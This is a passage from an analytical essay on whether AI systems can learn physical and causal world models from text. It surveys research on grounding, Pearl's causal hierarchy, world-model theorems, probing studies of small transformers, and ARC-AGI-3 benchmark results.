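Spiegel also argues that predicting the next word rewards shortcuts. Without knowing anything about size, a system can learn that "the apple is in the fridge" is an acceptable sentence and "the fridge is in the apple" isn't. With enough text, it could learn a separate rule for each such pair. That could happen, but such rules would fail on unfamiliar combinations of objects, so experiments can test whether a system relies on them.

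He doesn't think that adding images and actions to a language model will fix this. Developers usually convert each kind of data into a shared numerical code. He argues that this code leaves out details that separate components then have to fill in, so the system never forms a single coherent concept of, say, a plate. He would prefer one perception system for text, images and video, and one action system for writing and moving. He is objecting to how developers combine the data. Images could still be useful, and his own proposal would use them too.

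### What people know about things they have never seen

People blind from birth offer only a partial test of what people can learn from language, because they can still touch a glass, feel its weight and hear it break. Color is a better test than shape because they can't perceive it by touch.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), the psychologist Marina Bedny and her Johns Hopkins University colleagues Kim and Elli compared 20 people blind from birth with two groups of sighted people, one of 20 and one of 35. Participants ranked animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and color. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about everything except color.

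This is surprising because sighted people found color the easiest feature to put into words. If blind people learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on color. Their answers suggested that they instead inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. Someone who knows that a bat is a mammal can guess that it has fur, but this kind of reasoning doesn't reveal that elephants are gray.

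*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), a follow-up from the same group, found something similar. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs are red, but they had still learned how color works. Both groups thought two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to match in color than two cars, and they gave similar explanations.

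This suggests that people can learn a lot about appearance without seeing it, and that much of this knowledge comes from reasoning. Language models may have different strengths and weaknesses. A model's training text probably includes thousands of statements that bananas are yellow, so the model may do well on the facts that blind people miss. But that wouldn't show that it has also learned the explanations.

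Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American author, often comes up in this debate because she learned to write fluently about a world she couldn't see or hear. But her case doesn't show that language alone can teach someone what physical things are like. As Chalmers points out, she could touch, smell and taste, and she wasn't born deaf or blind. She lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, taught her the word "water" by spelling it into one of her hands while water ran over the other.

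Keller's education looks much like what Harnad recommended. She learned some words through touch and then used them to learn others, including words for things she could never perceive. That is good evidence for indirect grounding, but it is very little evidence about a learner with no senses at all. Chalmers knows of no person who has lacked every sense from birth.

### Comparing how models and people rate words

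Researchers can use language models to study learners that have had only text. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,442 English words with ratings psychologists had collected from thousands of people.

The ratings covered 18 dimensions. Seven, such as how pleasant a word is or how easy it is to picture, weren't tied to a particular sense or movement. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, such as a flower through smell. The last five measured how much they experience it by moving a part of the body, such as the hands or torso.

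Xu and colleagues tested two models trained on text, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, and two also trained on images, GPT-4 and Gemini. People disagree with each other about these ratings too, so the researchers tested whether a model's ratings matched a person's less closely than another person's did. The table counts the cases in which they found no evidence that the model's match was worse.

| Type of rating | Text-only models | Models also trained on images |
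|---|---|---|
| No particular sense or movement | 6 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Senses | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Movement | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The text-only models never matched people on the senses or on movement. All six successes in the bottom two rows were GPT-4's. Gemini, though trained on images, had none there, so training on images was not enough by itself.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether images were responsible for the improvement. If so, the models trained on images should have gained most on dimensions closely related to vision, and they did. How closely a dimension was related to vision explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Ratings for touch also improved, perhaps because people can usually see the things they can handle.

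Images may not deserve the credit, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways and OpenAI has not published enough detail to separate their effects. GPT-4 also came close to the human ratings on taste, which were almost unrelated to those on vision. Xu and colleagues report that a later model, DeepSeek-V3, performed comparably to GPT-4. DeepSeek trained that model on text. If the two are comparable on the visual dimensions, better training on text can produce much of the improvement that seemed to come from images.

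Xu and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the weakness on movement. Writers may rarely describe how their bodies move, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. The first is Kapor's point about tacit knowledge, and if it is right, more or better text could reduce the problem. More text would not help much if the second is right.

The researchers collected the GPT ratings in mid-2023, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best systems can do now. The task also differs from predicting physical events. A system could know that people experience flowers mainly by seeing and smelling them without knowing whether a vase will tip over, or the reverse.

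### What text conveys well and badly

Text is a good source of general facts about objects and the rules that connect them: china breaks, grease makes plates slippery, and heavy things are harder to stop. It also contains all of textbook physics. It conveys more about appearance than one might expect, because the way people talk about colors and shapes reflects how those colors and shapes are related.

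Text conveys bodily skill badly. The writer of a recipe tells the reader to fold in the egg whites gently, but not how hard to push, because the writer assumes that the reader has experience using their hands. Text is also a poor source of information about the particular objects in front of someone. If a person tilts a plate with a second plate resting on it, the top plate starts to slide when the tangent of the angle exceeds the coefficient of friction, a number for how well the two surfaces grip. With a coefficient of 0.2 it slides at about 11 degrees, and with 0.1 at about 6 degrees. A system can learn this rule from a book, and perhaps typical values for clean china, but no book contains the value for two particular greasy plates, which a person can find by tilting them and watching.

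So claim (a) is probably too strong. None of these arguments shows that a system couldn't learn from text to predict how ordinary objects behave, given a good enough description of the situation. But text can't provide that description if nobody has written one. Learning this way may also be very inefficient. A child learns that cups fall by dropping a few, whereas Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text.

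## Does general ability require a causal model, and can one be learned without acting?

A child who drops cups is running experiments, whereas a language model in pretraining learns only from text. Judea Pearl has argued that a system that only finds patterns in data can't reason about actions, however much data it has. If he is right, and if general intelligence requires such reasoning, then claim (c) is true in a causal form, and a machine can't become generally intelligent only by reading or watching. Several theorems bear on whether general intelligence requires causal reasoning and whether a system can learn it without acting.

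### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. The first two, *seeing* and *doing*, are P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)), which differed in the example of the family's notes on broken glasses. The third is *imagining* what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the glass that broke last night would have survived in the middle of the table. No experiment can answer that directly, because nobody can repeat last night.

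In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) use an invented drug to show that answers at different levels can differ greatly. About 74% of the patients who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet only 25% would survive if everybody were given the drug, compared with 40% if nobody were. The figures differ because the drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else, and doctors prescribe it mainly for a symptom that only resistant people have. At the level of imagining, only about 2% of the patients who died without the drug would have lived if they had taken it.

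The same authors prove a general result, the causal hierarchy theorem. It concerns structural causal models, which are sets of equations that compute each variable from its causes and from hidden background factors. For almost every such model, complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at the next level open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. More data from the same level and more computing power don't help, because that data doesn't contain the missing information.

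A lamp hangs above a pan. Let X = 1 when the lamp is on and Y = 1 when the pan is hot. An observer who never touches anything finds that the lamp is on half the time. The pan is hot 80% of the time when the lamp is on and 20% of the time when the lamp is off. In one kitchen that fits these records, the lamp is a heat lamp and warms the pan. In another, it is an indicator light that is on exactly when a hidden burner is on. The burner is on half the time, and the pan is hot with probability 0.8 when the burner is on and 0.2 when it is off.

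| | Heat lamp | Indicator light |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp happens to be on | 50% | 50% |
| Pan is hot when the lamp happens to be on | 80% | 80% |
| Pan is hot when the lamp happens to be off | 20% | 20% |
| Pan is hot if someone switches the lamp on | 80% | 50% |

The last row differs because switching on an indicator light by hand does not affect the burner. The burner is still on half the time, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. With the heat lamp, this probability is 0.8. The observer could never learn which kitchen it is by watching, but someone who switched the light on at 100 random moments would find the pan hot about 80 times if it is a heat lamp and about 50 times if it is an indicator light.

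The records narrow the answer a little. The lamp is on anyway half the time, and the pan is hot in 80% of those cases, which contributes 0.4 to P(Y=1 | do(X=1)). For the other half, nobody has seen whether the pan would be hot with the lamp on, so those cases could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5. If the observer allows for every possible hidden cause, the probability must therefore lie between 0.4 and 0.9. More observation gives more precise estimates of these limits but doesn't bring them closer together.

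Bareinboim and colleagues use the same trick in their proof. Given a model in which some variables depend on others, they construct a second model that produces identical observations, but in which a single hidden variable determines all the visible ones. Acting on one visible variable in this second model never affects another. It takes a subtler construction to show that knowing the effects of actions isn't enough to work out what would have happened had one acted differently, and there are exceptions, such as a system in which Y copies X.

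The theorem still allows an observer to learn about causes by watching, but only with some prior knowledge. An observer who already knows that there is no hidden burner, and that the pan doesn't somehow control the lamp, can conclude that the lamp warms the pan. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a related result, that causal inference without substantive assumptions works only in a "meager" set of models, one that is negligibly small in a topological sense. A passive learner therefore needs to get assumptions from somewhere, and one obvious source is text, which is full of statements about what causes what.

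### Coping with changed surroundings

None of this shows that a general intelligence needs to answer questions about doing. Many AI systems work well although nobody built a causal model into them, but they may have learned one anyway. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent which makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its surroundings must have learned an approximate causal model of those surroundings.

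"Good" means low regret, where regret is how much expected payoff the agent loses compared with the best possible policy. If regret is zero, the agent's choices determine the causal model exactly. If it is small, the errors in the model grow in proportion to it. The converse holds too, since an agent with a good enough causal model can work out low-regret decisions. The proof rests on several assumptions:

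- The agent's decision affects its payoff without changing the surroundings that the payoff depends on. Diagnosing a patient fits this description and steering a car doesn't. Richens and Everitt expect that the result would survive without this assumption, which mostly simplifies the proof.
- No single policy is best whatever the surroundings are like.
- The agent copes with every "local" change to every variable, such as fixing its value or shifting it by a set amount, and with every random mixture of such changes. It also knows which change has taken place.
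- The numbers describing the surroundings aren't finely tuned so that a cause leaves the expected payoff untouched. Such cases are infinitely rare, as in the hierarchy theorem.

The proof extracts the causal model from the agent's choices, as the lamp example illustrates. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly saying whether the pan is hot, without seeing the pan or the lamp. An experimenter tells it that she will switch the lamp on and, with probability 1 − q, also cool the pan. If p is P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), the pan is then hot with probability qp, so the best answer changes from "cold" to "hot" when q passes 1/(2p).

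If the agent changes its answer at q = 0.625, then p = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8, and the lamp is a heat lamp. If the lamp is an indicator light, p is 0.5 and the agent has no reason to say "hot" at any q below 1. The experimenter thus learns what the lamp does to the pan from the agent's choices alone. The full proof repeats this for many changes, starting with the variables that directly affect the payoff and working back through their chains of causes.

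Together with the hierarchy theorem, this is a serious argument against passive learning. Coping with change requires a causal model, and observation almost never determines one without further assumptions. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify.

The weak point is that the theorem assumes an agent that can cope with every possible change to every variable. No person can do that, and AGI only has to match people. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To decide well from the first day, the doctor must know roughly how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. That seems right, but a doctor's causal knowledge is incomplete. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have less complete causal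 models, so matching people probably requires a causal model, though an incomplete one.

The theorem also applies to agents that have to get things right without practice. By contrast, a doctor who can run tests on the new ward needs to know less on arrival.

### Pursuing many goals

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an intelligent agent could do without an internal model, because it can always look at the world itself. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal reason to doubt this. The agent in the paper faces new goals in the same environment, and its actions affect what happens next.

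They assume that the surroundings have finitely many states, that the agent sees the current state in full, and that it can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of what follows each action never change. A goal can consist of several sub-goals in sequence, or offer a choice between sequences. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals in a row that the agent can handle. Let δ be its failure rate, the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. Then anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for which goals can estimate P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

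√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event that happens half the time and an agent with a 10% failure rate, the error is at most about 0.11 when n = 51 and 0.03 when n = 501. Even an agent with a 90% failure rate yields a fairly accurate model if it can handle long enough goals, with an error of at most 0.1 when n = 501.

The proof relies on offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot has to slide a plate across a table 100 times, returning it to the same place after each attempt. With its first action, the robot must bet either that the plate will fall at most r times or that it will fall more than r times. If the plate falls 30% of the time, a perfect robot bets on "more than r" while r is small and switches its bet when r reaches 30. The value of r at which it switches reveals the probability. A less than perfect robot may switch a little early or late, which is why the error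 depends on δ.

An agent that only pursues immediate results needs no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind reveal nothing about the probabilities. The agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work.

They also tested the method on agents in a random artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered models would be accurate. The models were still accurate on average, and their errors shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

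The two results differ in how much causal knowledge an agent needs. An agent that meets new goals in an unchanging kitchen must know what its own actions lead to. It doesn't need to know whether the lamp heats the pan or the burner controls both, as long as it can predict how the whole kitchen will look after each action. An agent that copes with a rewired kitchen must know which of these is true. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new surroundings requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

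Two papers remove some of the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that sometimes act at random and see only part of their surroundings. An agent that sometimes acts at random must still learn how its surroundings work, although the model that can be recovered from its choices is less accurate. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) covers agents that do well on average, even if they fail badly at some goals. It also shows that an agent with a partial view must keep a memory that works like a set of beliefs about what it can't see, such as the fork behind the serving dish.

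Nayebi's results cover the level of doing but not the level of imagining. Even a perfect record of what follows each action doesn't answer every question about what would have happened under a different action.

### Does the model have to be a model of physics?

Neither of the Richens theorems shows that general ability requires a model of the physical world. In both, the "world" is whatever the agent's tasks depend on, which could be a chessboard, a set of computer files or a market. A system that only plays chess, for example, doesn't need to model friction. Nayebi states explicitly that an agent doesn't have to distinguish between situations that its tasks never test. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment.

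*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) objects to making world models part of the definition of reasoning. Mathematics, logic and many puzzles have explicit rules, and a system can reason about them without having learned anything from senses or movement. The paper argues that requiring a world model confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs. This seems a fair objection to the claim that language models can't *reason* because they don't know how plates slide. It is a weaker objection to claim (c), because AGI has to match people across the full range of tasks, and many of those tasks require physical knowledge of this kind.

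This is how the theorems support claim (c). Kitchen designers and insurance assessors work at desks, but their judgments have to stay sound when the floor is wet or the shelf is made of glass. If an AI handles such changes as well as they do, its choices must reflect an approximate causal model of ordinary objects. How detailed the model must be depends on the work. A designer needs to know roughly what will tip over, but can usually ignore the exact friction between two greasy plates.

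The theorems don't support the view that a body is necessary. They start from what an agent can do and make no reference to how it was trained. If one agent learned about cups from books and another by breaking them, and both choose equally well, the proofs imply that both have equally good models. The model can also be anywhere in the system, so a language model that passes physical questions to a simulator would qualify if the two together chose well.

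The proofs show only that the information in an agent's model is present in its pattern of choices. They do not show that the agent uses the model when it plans, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge.

### Reading about other people's experiments

If an AGI needs causal knowledge, the next question is whether it can get that knowledge without acting. Pearl's argument treats training data as observations, and the main reply is that much of it records interventions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that the results of an experiment are still evidence about an intervention when the learner only reads about them. The internet is full of people reporting what they did and what happened next, in repair guides and debugging accounts as well as in journals. A few dozen reports such as "I switched the lamp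 on myself and the pan stayed cold" would be enough to settle which kitchen the lamp is in.

Writers also state causal conclusions outright. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) gives the example of a physics textbook explaining that holding one of several linked oscillators still breaks the correlation between its neighbors. A model can learn from such sentences without running an experiment, and they tend to be true because their writers understand the physics.

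However, a record of an action is not always a record of an intervention in Pearl's sense. Every prescription in the drug example was an action, but the records are still misleading because the symptom that prompted the prescription was a sign that the patient would probably survive. Readers could correct for this if the records mentioned the symptom, and they wouldn't need to if the doctors had chosen patients by tossing a coin. Text often includes the reason for an action ("I pulled the plug to see what would happen"), but a silent video of someone moving a glass usually doesn't.

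Having the right records may not be enough, either. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) tested whether language models judge causes better when more of their pretraining data comes from interventions. It used artificial worlds in which X raises Y even though the two are negatively correlated, and varied the share of interventional data in six steps from none to all. Accuracy on the direction of the effect was 0.5 with no interventional data. As the share increased, accuracy fell to 0.3 and then 0.2, before rising to 0.4 for the last three mixtures, including the one that was entirely interventional. So a model trained only on interventional data can still fail to draw the right conclusion from it. However, the worlds were deliberately misleading, and the test doesn't show that larger models trained on ordinary text, with explanations, would do as badly.

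### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen and colleagues also tested the more ambitious idea that a passive learner might learn *how to find out* what causes what, and then do so once it can act. They compare this to becoming a scientist by reading a textbook about past experiments.

Their simplest test used five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links in every episode. In the first phase of an episode, an expert program set each variable in turn and observed the effect on the others. In the second, it was given a target variable and used those observations to choose the action that would maximize it. A neural network learned to imitate recordings of this expert and never acted during training.

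The researchers made sure that D never affected E in the training recordings, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated through a common cause. They then let the network act for itself in new episodes where D was the strongest influence on E. It carried out the experiments, discovered the link, and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's significantly better than they matched any of four simpler strategies, two of which relied on correlations.

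A harder version had ten variables, only five of which mattered in any episode, and a cue indicated which five. The network learned to experiment on just those five, even when that combination had not appeared in training.

Another test used pictures of objects that differed in color, shape and texture. One of these properties secretly determined which object earned a reward, and the learner could use a "magic wand" to change an object and see whether the reward followed. Networks trained to imitate an expert could run these experiments with new combinations of features. They learned much better when they were also trained to predict a short explanation of each result, such as that shape determined the reward.

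Finally, the researchers put this task into words for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that had been trained only to predict the next word. They showed it four worked examples in which one of two properties always mattered, such as color or shape. Then they gave it a case in which a third property mattered, such as texture. Chinchilla could solve it, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

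These results refute the strongest form of Pearl's argument, that a system trained on passive data can never get beyond correlations, but they don't refute a weaker form. The five-variable network still had to act during the test, because watching alone was not enough at that stage. It had learned a method passively, but it needed an experiment to learn about the particular system it was tested on, as a person would.

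The experiments were also small. The five-variable systems had no feedback loops, and there were few possible experiments to choose from. The researchers had picked Chinchilla's four examples because they worked well on similar tasks. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect models that also train by acting to learn more reliable strategies.

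### Are language models causal parrots?

Zečević, Willig and colleagues argue in *Causal Parrots* (2023) that language models only appear to understand causes. People write that heat lamps warm pans because heat lamps do warm pans. Such sentences state causal facts, and a language model can learn the correlations between them as it learns any others. It can then recite the answer when asked what will happen if someone switches on a heat lamp. Zečević and colleagues use the term "meta SCM" (SCM stands for structural causal model) for a causal model whose variables record facts about other causal models. They conjecture that something like this explains every case in which a language model answers a causal question correctly. In their own tests, the models of the time were poor even at reciting causal facts.

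For familiar objects the distinction may not matter much, since a recited answer can be correct and useful. It matters when objects or changes are unfamiliar, because Richens and Everitt's theorem requires a causal model in those cases. The five-variable network passed that kind of test. It can't have been reciting the link from D to E, because no recording contained that link, but it was a small network trained on a single kind of task. Chinchilla's success is weaker evidence, since the model was trained on a great deal of text about color, shape and texture, and its prompt included a walkthrough of the method. So passive training can produce more than recitation, but tests on unfamiliar cases are needed to find out how much of a large language model's causal talk goes beyond it.

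Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, suggests how a model could get beyond recitation during ordinary training. To predict text well, it has to learn which words make a difference to what comes next across an enormous range of contexts. Pietsch compares this to an experimenter who varies one circumstance at a time. Unlike an experimenter, though, a model can't choose what to vary and has to rely on whatever variation writers happened to produce. If nearly everyone who mentions the lamp also mentions a hot pan, the model may never be able to learn from the text which of the two makes the difference.

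Today's leading models don't learn only passively. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a model can write a program, run it, and revise it when it fails, which counts as intervention in the full sense. Most of this practice takes place on computers, so the causal knowledge it adds is mainly about software. A model can test what happens when it deletes a line of code, but to learn what happens when a greasy plate is tilted, it has to rely on people's records, a simulator, or someone to tilt the plate for it.

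## How well do language models handle physics and causes today?

Claim (b) is that current models can't predict what ordinary objects will do, including after someone acts on them. Researchers can test this by looking inside a network for something that works like a model of the situation, or by giving it problems and checking its answers. The first method can mislead because a network may contain a good model but fail to use it, and the second because a correct answer may have been in the training data.

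### Boards and maps inside language models

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data didn't include the rules or describe the board, but the model learned to continue a game with legal moves nearly every time.

The legal moves depend on where the discs are, so the researchers looked for a representation of the board inside the network. Their probe, a small separate network trained to read information from the larger one's activity, could identify which squares were empty and which color occupied the others. When they edited the activity to represent a slightly different board, the model's moves changed to fit that board. This showed that the model used the information to choose its moves, which the probe alone could not have shown.

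Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the model's representation of the board was simpler than it had seemed. The model marks each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of black or white, and a linear formula is enough to read these labels.

To test whether the model had memorized which moves tend to follow which, Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. The model still played legally in those games. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a look-up table is therefore an implausible explanation, since it would have no entries for those games.

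Othello-GPT learned only Othello. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied Llama 2, a family of models that Meta trained on ordinary text. They gave the models the names of places and found that a linear formula could turn the models' internal activity into a rough latitude and longitude, even for places they hadn't used to fit the formula. They could estimate dates in a similar way. The models had evidently organized scattered facts about places into something like a map.

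These results are evidence against the idea that language models contain nothing but statistics about words, but they are weaker evidence that the models understand physics. As Spiegel pointed out, a list of moves determines the state of an Othello board, but no description determines the state of a kitchen. Cities also stay in place, unlike the plates in a kitchen, which move when someone touches them.

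### A taxi that loses its place

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied a messier setting, the streets of Manhattan. They trained small language models on taxi routes, each written as a start, a destination and a list of turns. The best model chose legal turns 99% of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by its routes, it looked little like Manhattan. The model also did much worse when they forced the taxi to make detours. They concluded that it hadn't learned a coherent map.

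That conclusion now looks too strong. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the same model and found a nearly complete map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell at least 90% of the time from the model's internal activity that the taxi was there. When they edited this activity to place the taxi at another intersection, the model's next turn usually suited the new location.

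The model's problem was losing its place on the map. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns. The signal for the current intersection weakens when a ride has already been long and the destination is still far away, which almost never happened in training. The model may then mistake the intersection for another one and make a turn that is legal only there. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate on detours from 63.1% to 71.9%.

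So a model can have a good map and still behave as if it had none. This is only partly reassuring, because a robot that can predict how plates slide but loses track of which plate it is holding will still drop it.

The choice of training routes made a big difference. The model with the good map had learned from random walks through the city. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 17% of intersections in a model of the same size trained on nearly shortest routes. A random walk is more like an experiment because it includes the many turns that sensible drivers leave untried. This fits the earlier point that a passive learner depends on the variation in its data. The design of the network matters too. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that adding layers helped a lot on the taxi task.

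### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

A study of orbits by some of the same researchers comes closer to physics. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their paths. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of force that also covers falling glasses. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has learned anything like Newton's law. Their test went as follows:

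1. They simulated 10 million sequences of positions in invented solar systems, and trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect.
2. They made up new tasks in which the answer depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. In Newton's mechanics, these quantities determine what happens next.
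3. They trained copies of the network briefly on a few examples of each task and had them guess the remaining answers.
4. They compared the guesses with those of an "oracle", a simple program that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

The idea is that a few examples can't determine the remaining answers, so how a learner fills in the gaps reveals its assumptions. If the network already represented planets in Newton's terms, it should have given similar answers for two planets in nearly the same state. Often it didn't, and it gave similar answers for planets in very different states.

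One task was to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its star, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers gave the network 1% of the forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. When the program was given the oracle's predictions instead, it found the correct law every time.

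In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, neighboring bins were as unrelated as two random words. The network never fully learned which bins were close together, so it lacked the accurate distances it needed to work out a force that depends on distance.

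Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. Their network then predicted orbits well, but it did so in Kepler's way. When it could see 100 past positions, a linear formula could read the shape of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly, and the force less well. They got Newton's force only by letting the network see just two positions. The reason is that over a short time Δt, the next position is roughly

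r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a is the acceleration that gravity causes. A network that sees only the last two positions can't fit an ellipse, so it has to work out a.

This shows that a transformer can learn Newton's force from orbits, but the fix wouldn't carry over directly to the original study. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass, while the masses in the original study varied tenfold. When the mass varies, two positions are enough to work out how fast a planet is moving but not how hard its star is pulling.

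The network that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions than the one that computed forces, because it was less sensitive to noise. So training a system to predict doesn't necessarily lead it to learn causes. Fitting an ellipse works well as long as nothing disturbs the planet. If a rocket pushed the planet, an ellipse fitted to the old positions would be useless, but a system that computes forces could continue from the first two positions after the push. This is the same distinction Pearl draws between seeing and doing.

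These small networks were trained only on coordinates, while a large language model's training text contains Newton's law many times. Vafa and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on three leading models of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and an "outcome" for ten of them, and had to fill in the other outcomes. The outcome was the force, but the prompt didn't say so. The models mostly did badly. They almost certainly had the formula, so either they didn't recognize that the problem called for it, or they made mistakes in producing hundreds of numbers. The test doesn't show which.

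### Causal puzzles, and games without instructions

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin et al., 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, one of the best-known tests of causal reasoning in language models. Models must work out what causal conclusion follows from facts about which variables are correlated. For example, if A and B are unrelated but each is correlated with C, and no other variables are involved, then A and B must both be causes of C. The 17 models tested did little better than guessing. Training on similar puzzles raised the scores a lot, but they fell again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the puzzles, which suggests that the models had learned the wording more than the logic.

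*CLadder* (2023), also led by Jin, has about 10,000 questions covering Pearl's three levels and supplies the numbers needed to answer them. GPT-4 got 62% right, or 70% with a prompt that took it through the steps. Guessing would get about half right.

Those scores are out of date, since the models came before the long written-out reasoning that current systems use. Both tests also measure how well a model reasons from facts that somebody has already gathered. They don't measure whether it can decide what to try in order to gather facts itself, as a person in an unfamiliar kitchen has to.

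*ARC-AGI-3*, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests this more directly. It consists of abstract, turn-based games with no instructions. Players have to experiment to find out what the controls do, how the objects affect one another and what counts as winning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%.

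The scoring is harsh. For each level, a model earns the square of the ratio between the number of actions a person needed and the number it needed, up to a maximum of 1. A model that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 gets (10/20)² = 25%. A score below 1% therefore doesn't mean that a model failed 99% of the levels. Even so, the improvement since March has been enormous:

| When (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
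|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported the November scores on the standard setup, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also reported the 100%.

The two setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same kind of change helped an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the failures in March may therefore have been failures of memory. But the best score on the standard setup rose from under 1% to 79%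 in eight months, so most of the improvement must have come from the models.

Astra's notes help explain how it won. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra used its own algebraic shorthand to record where things were, how they interacted and what to do next. In a separate setup where it could run code, it built small simulators. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, others for combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened in the game. With the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels compared.

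This is good evidence of causal learning, because the rules were new and Astra discovered them by intervening, then used them to plan. Recalling text seems unlikely to have been enough.

Opus 5 might still have had practice at this *type* of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of one game before its first move, because the mechanics were common. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Newer models may do better, but Ning's results are a reason to discount Opus 5's jump somewhat.

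ARC Prize also notes that the games are deterministic, with fixed rules and goals, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect. At a real dinner, a greasy plate that stayed put last time may slide this time, and no one can restart the dinner if it does.

### Textbook physics and unfamiliar scenes

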